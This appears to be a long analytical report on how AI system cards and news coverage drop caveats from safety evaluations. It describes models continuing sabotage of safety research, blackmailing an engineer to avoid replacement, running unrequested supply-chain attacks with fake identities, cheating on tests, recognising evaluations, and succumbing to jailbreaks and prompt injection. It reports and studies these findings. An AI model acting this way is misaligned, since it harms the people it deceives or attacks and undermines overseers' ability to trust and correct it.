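UK AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the final safeguards with single harmful requests. The partner got no compliance, whereas UK AISI's team got answers within hours using a jailbreak it had developed. The most likely explanation is that the safeguards are better at stopping attacks that are already public than attacks designed to defeat them. A summary that included only the partner's result would make the safeguards seem stronger than they are, and one that included only UK AISI's result would make them seem weaker.

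"Extremely difficult" fairly describes the kind of jailbreak that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic designed the safeguards mainly against long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it believes these enable widespread abuse. It also regards universal jailbreaks as more dangerous than ones that work for a single task. Nobody listed in the table found a universal jailbreak for cyber tasks. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. The summary omits that the claim is about sustained attacks and does not hold for getting a single harmful answer.

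The summary also omits how long the safeguards are expected to hold. In the body, Anthropic writes that it does not expect them to be perfectly robust, but does expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. A security officer who reads "extremely difficult" could easily assume the safeguards would last much longer than several days, and would plan differently after reading the fuller statement.

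Anthropic discloses the weaknesses of the bug bounties. Participants could not use the API, which would have allowed heavy automation, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards had blocked them. Identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5, so the figure of 100,000 attempts comes from a different model with similar safeguards. If the private bounty's 2,000 attempts were independent, the rule of 3/*n* would put the success rate below about 0.15%, but submissions from the same few people are unlikely to be independent. The limit also applies only to attackers who work under the same restrictions.

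UK AISI's result would be just as easy to exaggerate. The headline "British testers broke Claude's safeguards within hours" would be true of single questions but false of complete attacks. A headline writer would be most likely to cut UK AISI's warnings that its findings are interim and that the time it took does not measure how robust these safeguards are relative to others. UK AISI gives the second warning because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

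In the same paragraph of the summary, Anthropic states that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This reads like a comparison of scores, but the cyber chapter contains no capability scores for Fable 5. Anthropic infers the similarity from how consistently the filters that redirect requests to Opus 4.8 responded. On one software exploitation benchmark, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5, the stronger model, was presumably doing the work until then, and Anthropic reports no measurement of how far it got.

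### Where the summary keeps its caveats

Anthropic handles biological risk much better. It states in the executive summary that its verdict on novel weapons (CB-2) is much less clear than for earlier models, and warns that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone who read only the summary would correctly understand that the decision was close.

A verdict of "not crossed, but much less clearly than before" is a good summary of the evidence in the body of the report. The strongest single sign that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which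 suggests that the model had made up for the missing expertise. However, reviewers across several exercises found that the model rarely had original ideas and tended to carry on with plans whose flaws it had itself detected. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the designs would work.

The executive summary's warning is about the model without safeguards, and the public version has them, so a reader might conclude that the danger is mostly hypothetical. The summary omits Anthropic's statement in the body that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic does not currently believe that such states are prioritising this. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant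 uncertainty.

### The correction of 25 June

One mismatch in the card was an outright error, and it made the model sound more dangerous. In the executive summary, Anthropic described the alignment risk (the risk that the model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", but in the body it gave the rating as "very low". Anthropic published the card on 9 June, and the error was still in the 11 June version. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary and recorded the change at the front of the document.

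Anyone who compared the two passages could have found this misstatement. It had been public for 16 days, and correcting the card does not correct any copies that journalists and analysts made in that time. The misstatement is also evidence that not every discrepancy between a summary and its source is meant to flatter the developer.

After the correction, the summary still omits part of Anthropic's rating. The body of the report rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The summary states that the risk "remains" very low and that general release has created new ways for harm to arise. The missing comparison would not change a reader's view of whether the risk is acceptable today, but it would show anyone tracking risk across several models that the level rose with Mythos Preview and had not come back down.

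### A prompt-injection result left out

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents. It cites, for example, coding and computer-use tests in which Mythos 5 scored between the other two models, and adds that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside company's prompt injection benchmark.

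All of this matches the body of the report. In the coding tests, 0.45% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 without extra safeguards, compared with none against Mythos Preview and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. But the pattern was different in a third setting Anthropic tested, in which the model used a web browser. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with each model using extended reasoning.

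| Safeguards | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Those deployed at the time | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Updated version, not yet deployed | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

With the safeguards that users actually had, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 about 13 times as often as against Opus 4.8 and about three times as often as against Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges in the body of the report that Mythos 5 did worse than both. The words "for example" in the summary indicate that there were other tests, but Grice's maxims explain why most people would assume the examples were representative. Lack of space hardly excuses the omission, since the summary paragraph has only three sentences and one of them is about the record result.

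The omission mattered to any company about to let the model browse the web on its behalf. It would matter less if Anthropic deployed the updated safeguards, as it says it plans to, because no attack succeeded against them in any of 129 test scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Conversely, "Claude's new model falls for 30% of attacks" would be a misleading headline, because the figure comes from tests with the safeguards off and attacks prepared by professional red-teamers, so it is not the rate people would face in ordinary browsing.

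### Sabotage in prefilled tests

In its alignment paragraph, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. UK AISI's results in the body match that description in one kind of test but contradict it in another.

UK AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5 act as an AI research agent inside a company and looked for attempts to compromise safety research. The model made none when it worked from a clean start. It also partly refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the three earlier models. But in prefilled tests, where the record already contained sabotage, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

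UK AISI is uncertain what the increase implies for real risk, and notes that the model may never encounter such records in deployment. It still calls the increase noteworthy, for three reasons. A deployed model might drift into misconduct, perhaps after misunderstanding what a user wanted, and a tendency to continue would prolong the misconduct. One misaligned copy of a model might also be able to spread its behaviour to other copies by writing the records that they continue. A model that continues sabotage might be more likely to start it elsewhere, though UK AISI does not know whether such a link exists.

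The wording of the finding becomes milder towards the front of the card. UK AISI reports a "significantly higher rate". About 30 pages earlier, in its key findings on alignment, Anthropic calls the model "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefilled attacks than other recent Claude models, and adds that it does not find the behaviour fully novel or actively dangerous. The executive summary omits the subject. In its launch post, Anthropic writes that the level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and leaves out even the remark that the model is slightly behind Mythos Preview.

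A two-page summary could reasonably leave the result out, because the testers started the sabotage in these tests and knowing about it would not change a person's choice of chatbot. But when a company lets the model work unsupervised for hours, a long record of earlier actions is normal and can contain mistakes. That company would want to know that, on this one measure, the model is about 14 times as likely as Opus 4.8 to continue the sabotage. The phrase "roughly comparable" conceals this difference.

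When UK AISI showed Mythos 5 pairs of records and asked which came from real use, the model picked correctly 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview. UK AISI therefore cannot be confident that the model's good behaviour in its tests represents its behaviour in deployment. Anthropic includes a version of this caveat in the executive summary, warning that evaluation awareness is significant and that the model does not always voice it.

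In the same paragraph of the summary, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is more aligned than models from other developers. The main evidence is a set of 173 simulated scenarios that the non-profit Meridian Labs ran with UK AISI. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 appeared to tie with other recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all of six measures. The scenarios come from a public tool that Anthropic originally released, and Anthropic notes that realistic simulation is especially difficult because the tool has no real software to work with. The claim may well be right, but the summary doesn't indicate that it depends on a small benchmark.

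### The same result retold by a critic

Anthropic's critics also left out the prefilled test's condition when they described its result, with the opposite effect. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's news article about the findings, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, states that UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

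The figure of seven is the ratio of 14% to 2%. Simula does not mention that these figures come from prefilled tests, or that the model sabotaged nothing when it started with a clean record. Most readers would conclude that the model undermines research seven times as often in ordinary work. Restoring the condition would completely change that conclusion, so by the restoration test this omission is as clear as any in Anthropic's summary. Simula also describes compromising safety research as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour, whereas UK AISI describes sabotage of AI safety research by a model employed as a research agent. The comparison with "older versions" understates the difference for two of the three models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, for which the ratio is 14.

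The article summarises a longer CAISS analysis, *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*, which may include a condition that the article omits. The fault described here is therefore the article's, and it should not count against the researchers' work unless the full analysis has been checked.

Simula also claims that Anthropic reports its safety regressions, but quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The three it names are sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and conversations about self-harm. The table compares the executive summary with these three results and three others where the card reports that Mythos 5 or Fable 5 did worse than an earlier Claude model.

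| Result in the body of the card | In the executive summary |
|---|---|
| More continued sabotage in prefilled tests | Omitted |
| More successful prompt injections during browser use | Omitted |
| Weaker responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm | Disclosed, with a note that new instructions on claude.ai largely dealt with it |
| Reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 | Behaviour disclosed, increase omitted |
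| Reasoning text that is harder to interpret | Disclosed |
| More collusion on prices in a simulated business than Opus 4.8 | Omitted |

Simula's criticism is right about two of its three examples but wrong about the third, because Anthropic states the regression on self-harm plainly in the summary. However, the fix described in the accompanying note about claude.ai is in the instructions Anthropic gives the model in its own app, so it may not apply to people who use the model through another company's product.

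The last row of the table shows how much such results depend on their conditions. Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, had Fable 5 run a vending-machine business against other models and warned them all that only the most profitable would continue operating. Fable 5 was the only one to initiate price-fixing. It also remarked that the business was a simulation, and it refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure. A summary would be poor if it reduced this episode to "Claude fixes prices" or left it out. Anthropic built its test for destructive actions from past sessions in which a Claude model had done damage. The test still flagged only 1% to 2% of sessions, so the behaviour was rare, though more common than with Opus 4.8.

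According to Simula, CAISS found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common to the leading developers. It also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data). A critic who left out those findings would make Anthropic look unusually bad.

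### Limits of hand-picked comparisons

The omissions in Anthropic's summary are easy to verify because both texts are public. Their frequency is harder to estimate, because the executive summary contains dozens of claims and a person looking for mismatches will spend more time on the sentences that seem too smooth. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose the sentences in advance, check all of them and have at least two people judge independently which omissions are material. Sensible people could disagree, for example, about whether the omission concerning the vending-machine result is material.

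Comparing a summary only with the rest of the developer's own card also puts the more open developer at a disadvantage. Readers can see the gap between Anthropic's sentence about METR and METR's actual view because Anthropic printed METR's statement in the card. OpenAI, as described earlier, paraphrased METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in a short paragraph and left out the figures. Readers who made the same comparison for OpenAI would find less to criticise, although its card contains less information. Using the evaluator's own report as the source removes this bias, but only where the evaluator has published one.

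Readers cannot tell from the texts alone why a caveat is missing. Anthropic's summary omitted both unfavourable results, such as the browser tests, and favourable ones, such as the drop in partial refusals. The mistaken "low" made the company look slightly worse. This mixture could reflect haste and lack of space, or some selective presentation. Finding out which would require seeing drafts or asking the people involved.

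Anthropic tried to compare part of the card with its internal discussions, which outsiders cannot do. It gave Mythos Preview access to many of the company's internal chat channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment chapter was misleading or left out important concerns. In a review that Anthropic prints in full, the model judged the chapter fair. It wrote that every substantive concern it had found in the internal record appeared in the chapter with quantitative results, but that competitive considerations had limited the detail in a few places. The review covered only the alignment chapter, so it could not have shown that the executive summary left out the prefilled tests. Mythos Preview had also given Anthropic a separate list of candidate concerns, which Anthropic did not print with the review. Anthropic comments that the review seems slightly warmer in tone than that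 list would justify.

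## Well-known findings retold without their conditions

News stories reach many more people than a system card does, and a headline has far less room than a two-page executive summary. Journalists, bloggers and officials have retold a few evaluations so often that a reader can trace a condition from the evaluator's page to the headline and see where it was left out. In several cases, only the headline left out a condition that the article included.

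### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, outperform experts on many written tests of virology, but that does not show that they can help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such help among 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them used the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 used the internet alone. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. The models' safety filters were off.

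The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a benign virus as the product. Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main outcome, completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. So few people completed all three that the researchers added an unplanned analysis pooling the evidence from all five tasks in the trial.

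| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Success with AI relative to internet only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |
| All three core tasks, unplanned analysis | Modelled | Modelled | 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical single task, unplanned analysis | Modelled | Modelled | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |

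A writer could summarise the trial as "AI gave novices no uplift" or as "AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed". Both summaries have a basis in the table, but either one is misleading without the rest of the results there.

Summarizing the result as "no uplift" mistakes a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there was none. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The observed rates were much lower, and the researchers calculate that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

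The figure "1.4 times" suggests more precision than the trial supports, because the uncertainty interval includes the possibility that AI made success about a quarter less likely. The figure also describes a typical single task, not the whole sequence, and a ratio doesn't show how rare success was. Applying the modeled ratio for the core tasks, 1.32, to the 6.6% who succeeded with only the internet gives about 8.7%, or about two extra successes for every 100 beginners.

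A fairer sentence would be "Mid-2025 AI models probably did not help beginners a great deal, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit." Hong and colleagues similarly report in their abstract no substantial increase in completion but a modest performance benefit.

In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift" and that four people completed the core tasks with AI, one fewer than without. In statistics, "significant" describes how easily chance could explain a difference, but most newspaper readers will take the phrase to mean that the models hardly helped. The article omits the trial's low power, the interval and the estimate of 1.4. It does keep the condition about dates, explaining that four models with better biological capabilities came out before the results did. It also quotes a senior author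 who warns against dismissing the fact that any beginners succeeded.

The headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* makes the trial's result sound more alarming than it was. The 69% figure is correct, but it applies only to growing human cells, the first of the core tasks, and 55% of the internet-only group also succeeded at it. The writer does report near the top of the article that the trial found no significant overall improvement.

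The researchers' own short account is the most careful. Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, gives the range from 0.69 to 2.4 in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Active Site reports there that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the figure in the full paper is 21 of 22, presumably because the two texts divide the work differently. Both counts support the same conclusion, so the difference would be immaterial under the restoration test.

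Summaries can also easily omit the conditions of elicitation. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers points out that the trial measured the models in combination with the participants' skill at using them, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. The results may therefore understate what a more practised user could achieve. The organiser still considers them informative because they surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

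Some readers also retold the trial with an explanation attached, which was that AI failed to help because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no text can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the correct fragments, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made a final attempt that could have worked. The success rate at the bench could thus have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the first count implied. (Those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.)

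This considerably weakens the reassuring explanation, because choosing fragments is a purely computational step and the models often gave bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The "mid-2025" caveat therefore matters to anyone who uses the trial to judge a current model, and more so with every release.

### Mythos Preview on a simulated network

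In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

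Several test conditions made success easier than it would be against a well-run company. UK AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. But each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so the model might have done better with more. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model is "at least" capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once an attacker has got inside.

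The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* includes the most important condition in its headline and mentions the missing defenders in the key points below. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, includes no condition, although the article soon explains that the attack was simulated. The quotation marks suggest that the institute called the capability unprecedented. That word does not appear in the institute's post, which describes a "step up" over earlier models, but it may come from another statement.

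A third writer, Quinn, used the same evaluation to reassure readers. *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* correctly reports that UK AISI could not determine whether the model can attack well-defended systems, but a line introducing the article claims that the model "struggles more with complex, real-world attack chains". UK AISI had tested no real-world attacks, and the model's 3 successes in 10 attempts were the first by any model. Computing's headline and the introduction to Quinn's article would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether the model was a serious threat, and both omit that the evidence came from a simulation.

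The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) took UK AISI's evaluation as independent support for Anthropic's claim that Mythos is exceptionally good at finding security vulnerabilities. The evaluation does provide some support, since UK AISI observed the model discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities without help. However, the builders of The Last Ones, a simulated network used in the evaluation, had planted a route through it for an attacker to find. UK AISI's April post calls such networks vulnerable but does not list the planted route among their differences from real ones. UK AISI made the planted route prominent only in December, when it contrasted the simulation with a harder one. Willison did report that the results improved as the testers spent more money on tokens, a caveat that many accounts would omit.

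A month after the first test, UK AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones since the first test could easily be chance, so the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress. The headline of The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes the model as clearing "all" of the institute's cyberattack simulations. There were two simulations, and the model counted as clearing one if it finished at least once in ten attempts.

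Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the equipment that runs an industrial plant, also shows why a reported failure needs its caveat. When the first version of Mythos failed it in April, UK AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office systems that came first. The summary "Mythos cannot attack industrial plants" would have been unsupported at the time and would have looked wrong a month later.

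### A harder network

UK AISI's next simulation, Zero Energy, removed some of the conditions that had made April's result less alarming. It is a small company network with much stronger security and no planted route. The table compares the two tests. Details of the second come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and other coverage.

| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
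|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful attempts | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Planted route for the attacker | Yes | No |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection, but one important Windows feature switched off |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Further inside than intended, without login details |

GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two OpenAI models that succeeded, solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to Help Net Security, the models' safeguards were off, the computers lacked recent security updates, and the models had the narrow goal of recovering one administrator's encrypted password. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

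The Engadget headline *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* uses the time from the fastest of the 12 runs. The median was about 15 hours, which Engadget reports in its second paragraph. The difference would matter to a security team working out how quickly it must respond to an intruder. Engadget also reports that the safeguards were off, but omits the router error.

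By contrast, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* makes the result look less serious than it was, through a misstatement rather than an omission. The article opens with the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside one, and it quotes UK AISI's account of the error at length. But it calls Zero Energy a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how UK AISI had described The Last Ones.

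The most careful retelling came from Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. His caveats did not weaken this advice, which is sound even if the models can beat only some defences.

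### Attacks that nobody requested

In another test, UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task inside a simulation to see whether it would attack targets outside the task's scope without being asked. The most serious attack was a supply chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. During its attacks, Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

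The classifiers designed to block this kind of activity were off. UK AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. UK AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside one. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. This exchange makes the behaviour look a little less defiant, although in some runs Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

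The Help Net Security headline omits that the attacks were simulated, but the article's second paragraph makes this clear. The phrase "despite being told not to" also needs qualification. After UK AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still carried out complete attacks "occasionally", but Help Net Security gives no rate for those runs. A reader who combines the headline with the 29.2% may conclude that the model ignored an explicit prohibition almost a third of the time, which the reported evidence does not establish.

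The word "simulated" matters especially here because UK AISI has also reported a real incident. In 10 of 122 runs of a different security challenge, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. None were part of the Astra result, but a summary that omits "simulated" makes it easy to confuse the two.

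Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* ("GPT-6 Astra can carry out supply chain attacks") presents the result as confirmation of Astra's hacking ability. The Italian article makes clear that the test was a simulation with the filters disabled. It also mentions, as Help Net Security's account does not, that the model had first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. But it leaves out the rates, and its headline turns a finding about what the model chose to do into one about what it can do. The two call for different responses, because better monitoring and instructions might deal with a bad choice, while anyone who gets past the filters can also use an ability.

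Other tests of the same model point in the opposite direction. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports that in one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Socket warns that such results do not establish that the model will respect its limits everywhere. The evidence therefore supports both "Astra is better behaved than Sol" and "Astra is worse behaved than Sol", each for its own kind of test. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's limitations section to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability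 across settings. Summaries written before then were based on a version with fewer caveats.

### A score that depended on cheating

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how the model's cheating is scored, and retellings preserved this condition better than they did the main condition of any other well-known result. The highest of METR's three estimates, more than 270 hours, is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. The middle estimate, 71 hours, lacks data from several of the most informative long tasks because METR had to discard those runs.

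Journalists explained this well. Transformer compares METR to someone whose bathroom scale shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 with boots on, and who sensibly stops trusting the scale. eWeek clarifies that a time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. R&D World prints all three estimates and the very wide interval around the middle one, but both it and The Decoder report the model's record cheating rate without METR's condition about the harness.

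A less noticeable omission is METR's interpretation of the cheating. The Decoder reported in its headline that the model cheats on software tests "more than any model before it", which most readers will take as bad news about safety. METR was partly reassured. OpenAI had detected the model's misconduct and told METR about it, which suggests to METR that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR also credits OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training against the model's visible reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. But METR warns that it might become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

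Given that warning, Astra's smaller number of flags in office simulations could mean that it behaves better or that it is harder to catch, and the count alone does not show which. But if many faults and few faults are both grounds for concern, the number of faults is weak evidence either way, and the quality of the monitoring matters more. METR acknowledges that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot check this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

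### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

The oldest and best-known of these findings comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In the test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values.

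Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. Anthropic reported that when the model had more freedom, it strongly preferred ethical means such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% blackmail rate comes from a situation built to draw out blackmail. It is very weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where the same combination of secret, motive and lack of alternatives would be rare.

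TechCrunch's headline of 22 May was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, and the BBC's the next day was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Someone who saw only these headlines would have expected blackmail whenever anyone tried to switch the model off. Both articles went on to explain that Anthropic had restricted the model's options, and the BBC added that the model preferred ethical means, so people who read to the end would have understood the finding reasonably well.

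Coverage of a single system card had made blackmail seem peculiar to Anthropic's model, but later testing found it in other developers' models too. Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and published the results in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

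The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. This weakens the objection that the model was play-acting in an obvious test, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour. The researchers knew of no such blackmail in real deployments. With its conditions restored, the finding is that several leading models of 2025, under severe and artificial pressure, would blackmail a person, which is narrower than the headlines implied but still serious.

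### What a handful of cases cannot measure

Like the hand-picked sentences from Anthropic's summary, these cases cannot show how often writers drop a material caveat. They could overstate the frequency, because a dull result that reporters retold accurately would not have been selected. They could also understate it, because famous results attract specialist reporters who read the evaluator's own page, while a minor result may reach the public through one hurried rewrite of a press release.

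Counting omissions would also require deciding whether to treat the headline or the whole article as the summary. The BBC and Help Net Security each left a material condition out of the headline but included it in the article. The right choice depends on how many people read past the headline, which can't be determined from the articles. Researchers who study exaggeration in science news avoid the selection problem by starting from a complete set of press releases instead of the memorable ones.

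## Audits of how often reports leave out qualifying information

Researchers need a fixed list of what an evaluation report should contain, and a group of reports to check against it, to count omissions rather than just collect striking examples. Several teams ran such checks in 2025. They scored full reports, not summaries, so their counts show how much qualifying information was already missing before anyone summarized the reports.

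### Chemical and biological tests

The most detailed list is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which has 28 criteria in six groups. Eight researchers wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | What a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger each test concerns, the scores that would count for or against it, and a sample question with an answer |
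| Test design | The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why a human comparison was not feasible |
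| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements |

Most criteria give half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a fuller one. For example, a developer earns half a point for printing one sample question and a full point if it also says whether the question is typical. A detail counts only if it appears in the developer's own report, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that the test's designers published elsewhere unless it repeats them. The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a complete description of a poor test.

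Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements and invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
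|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Much of the information missing from each report was of a kind that a competitor had published. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more developers, and eight were met fully. (The total is 23 because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.)

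No report met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. The missing sample questions matter most when a test is private. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and the steps for making them, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning, which are very different abilities.

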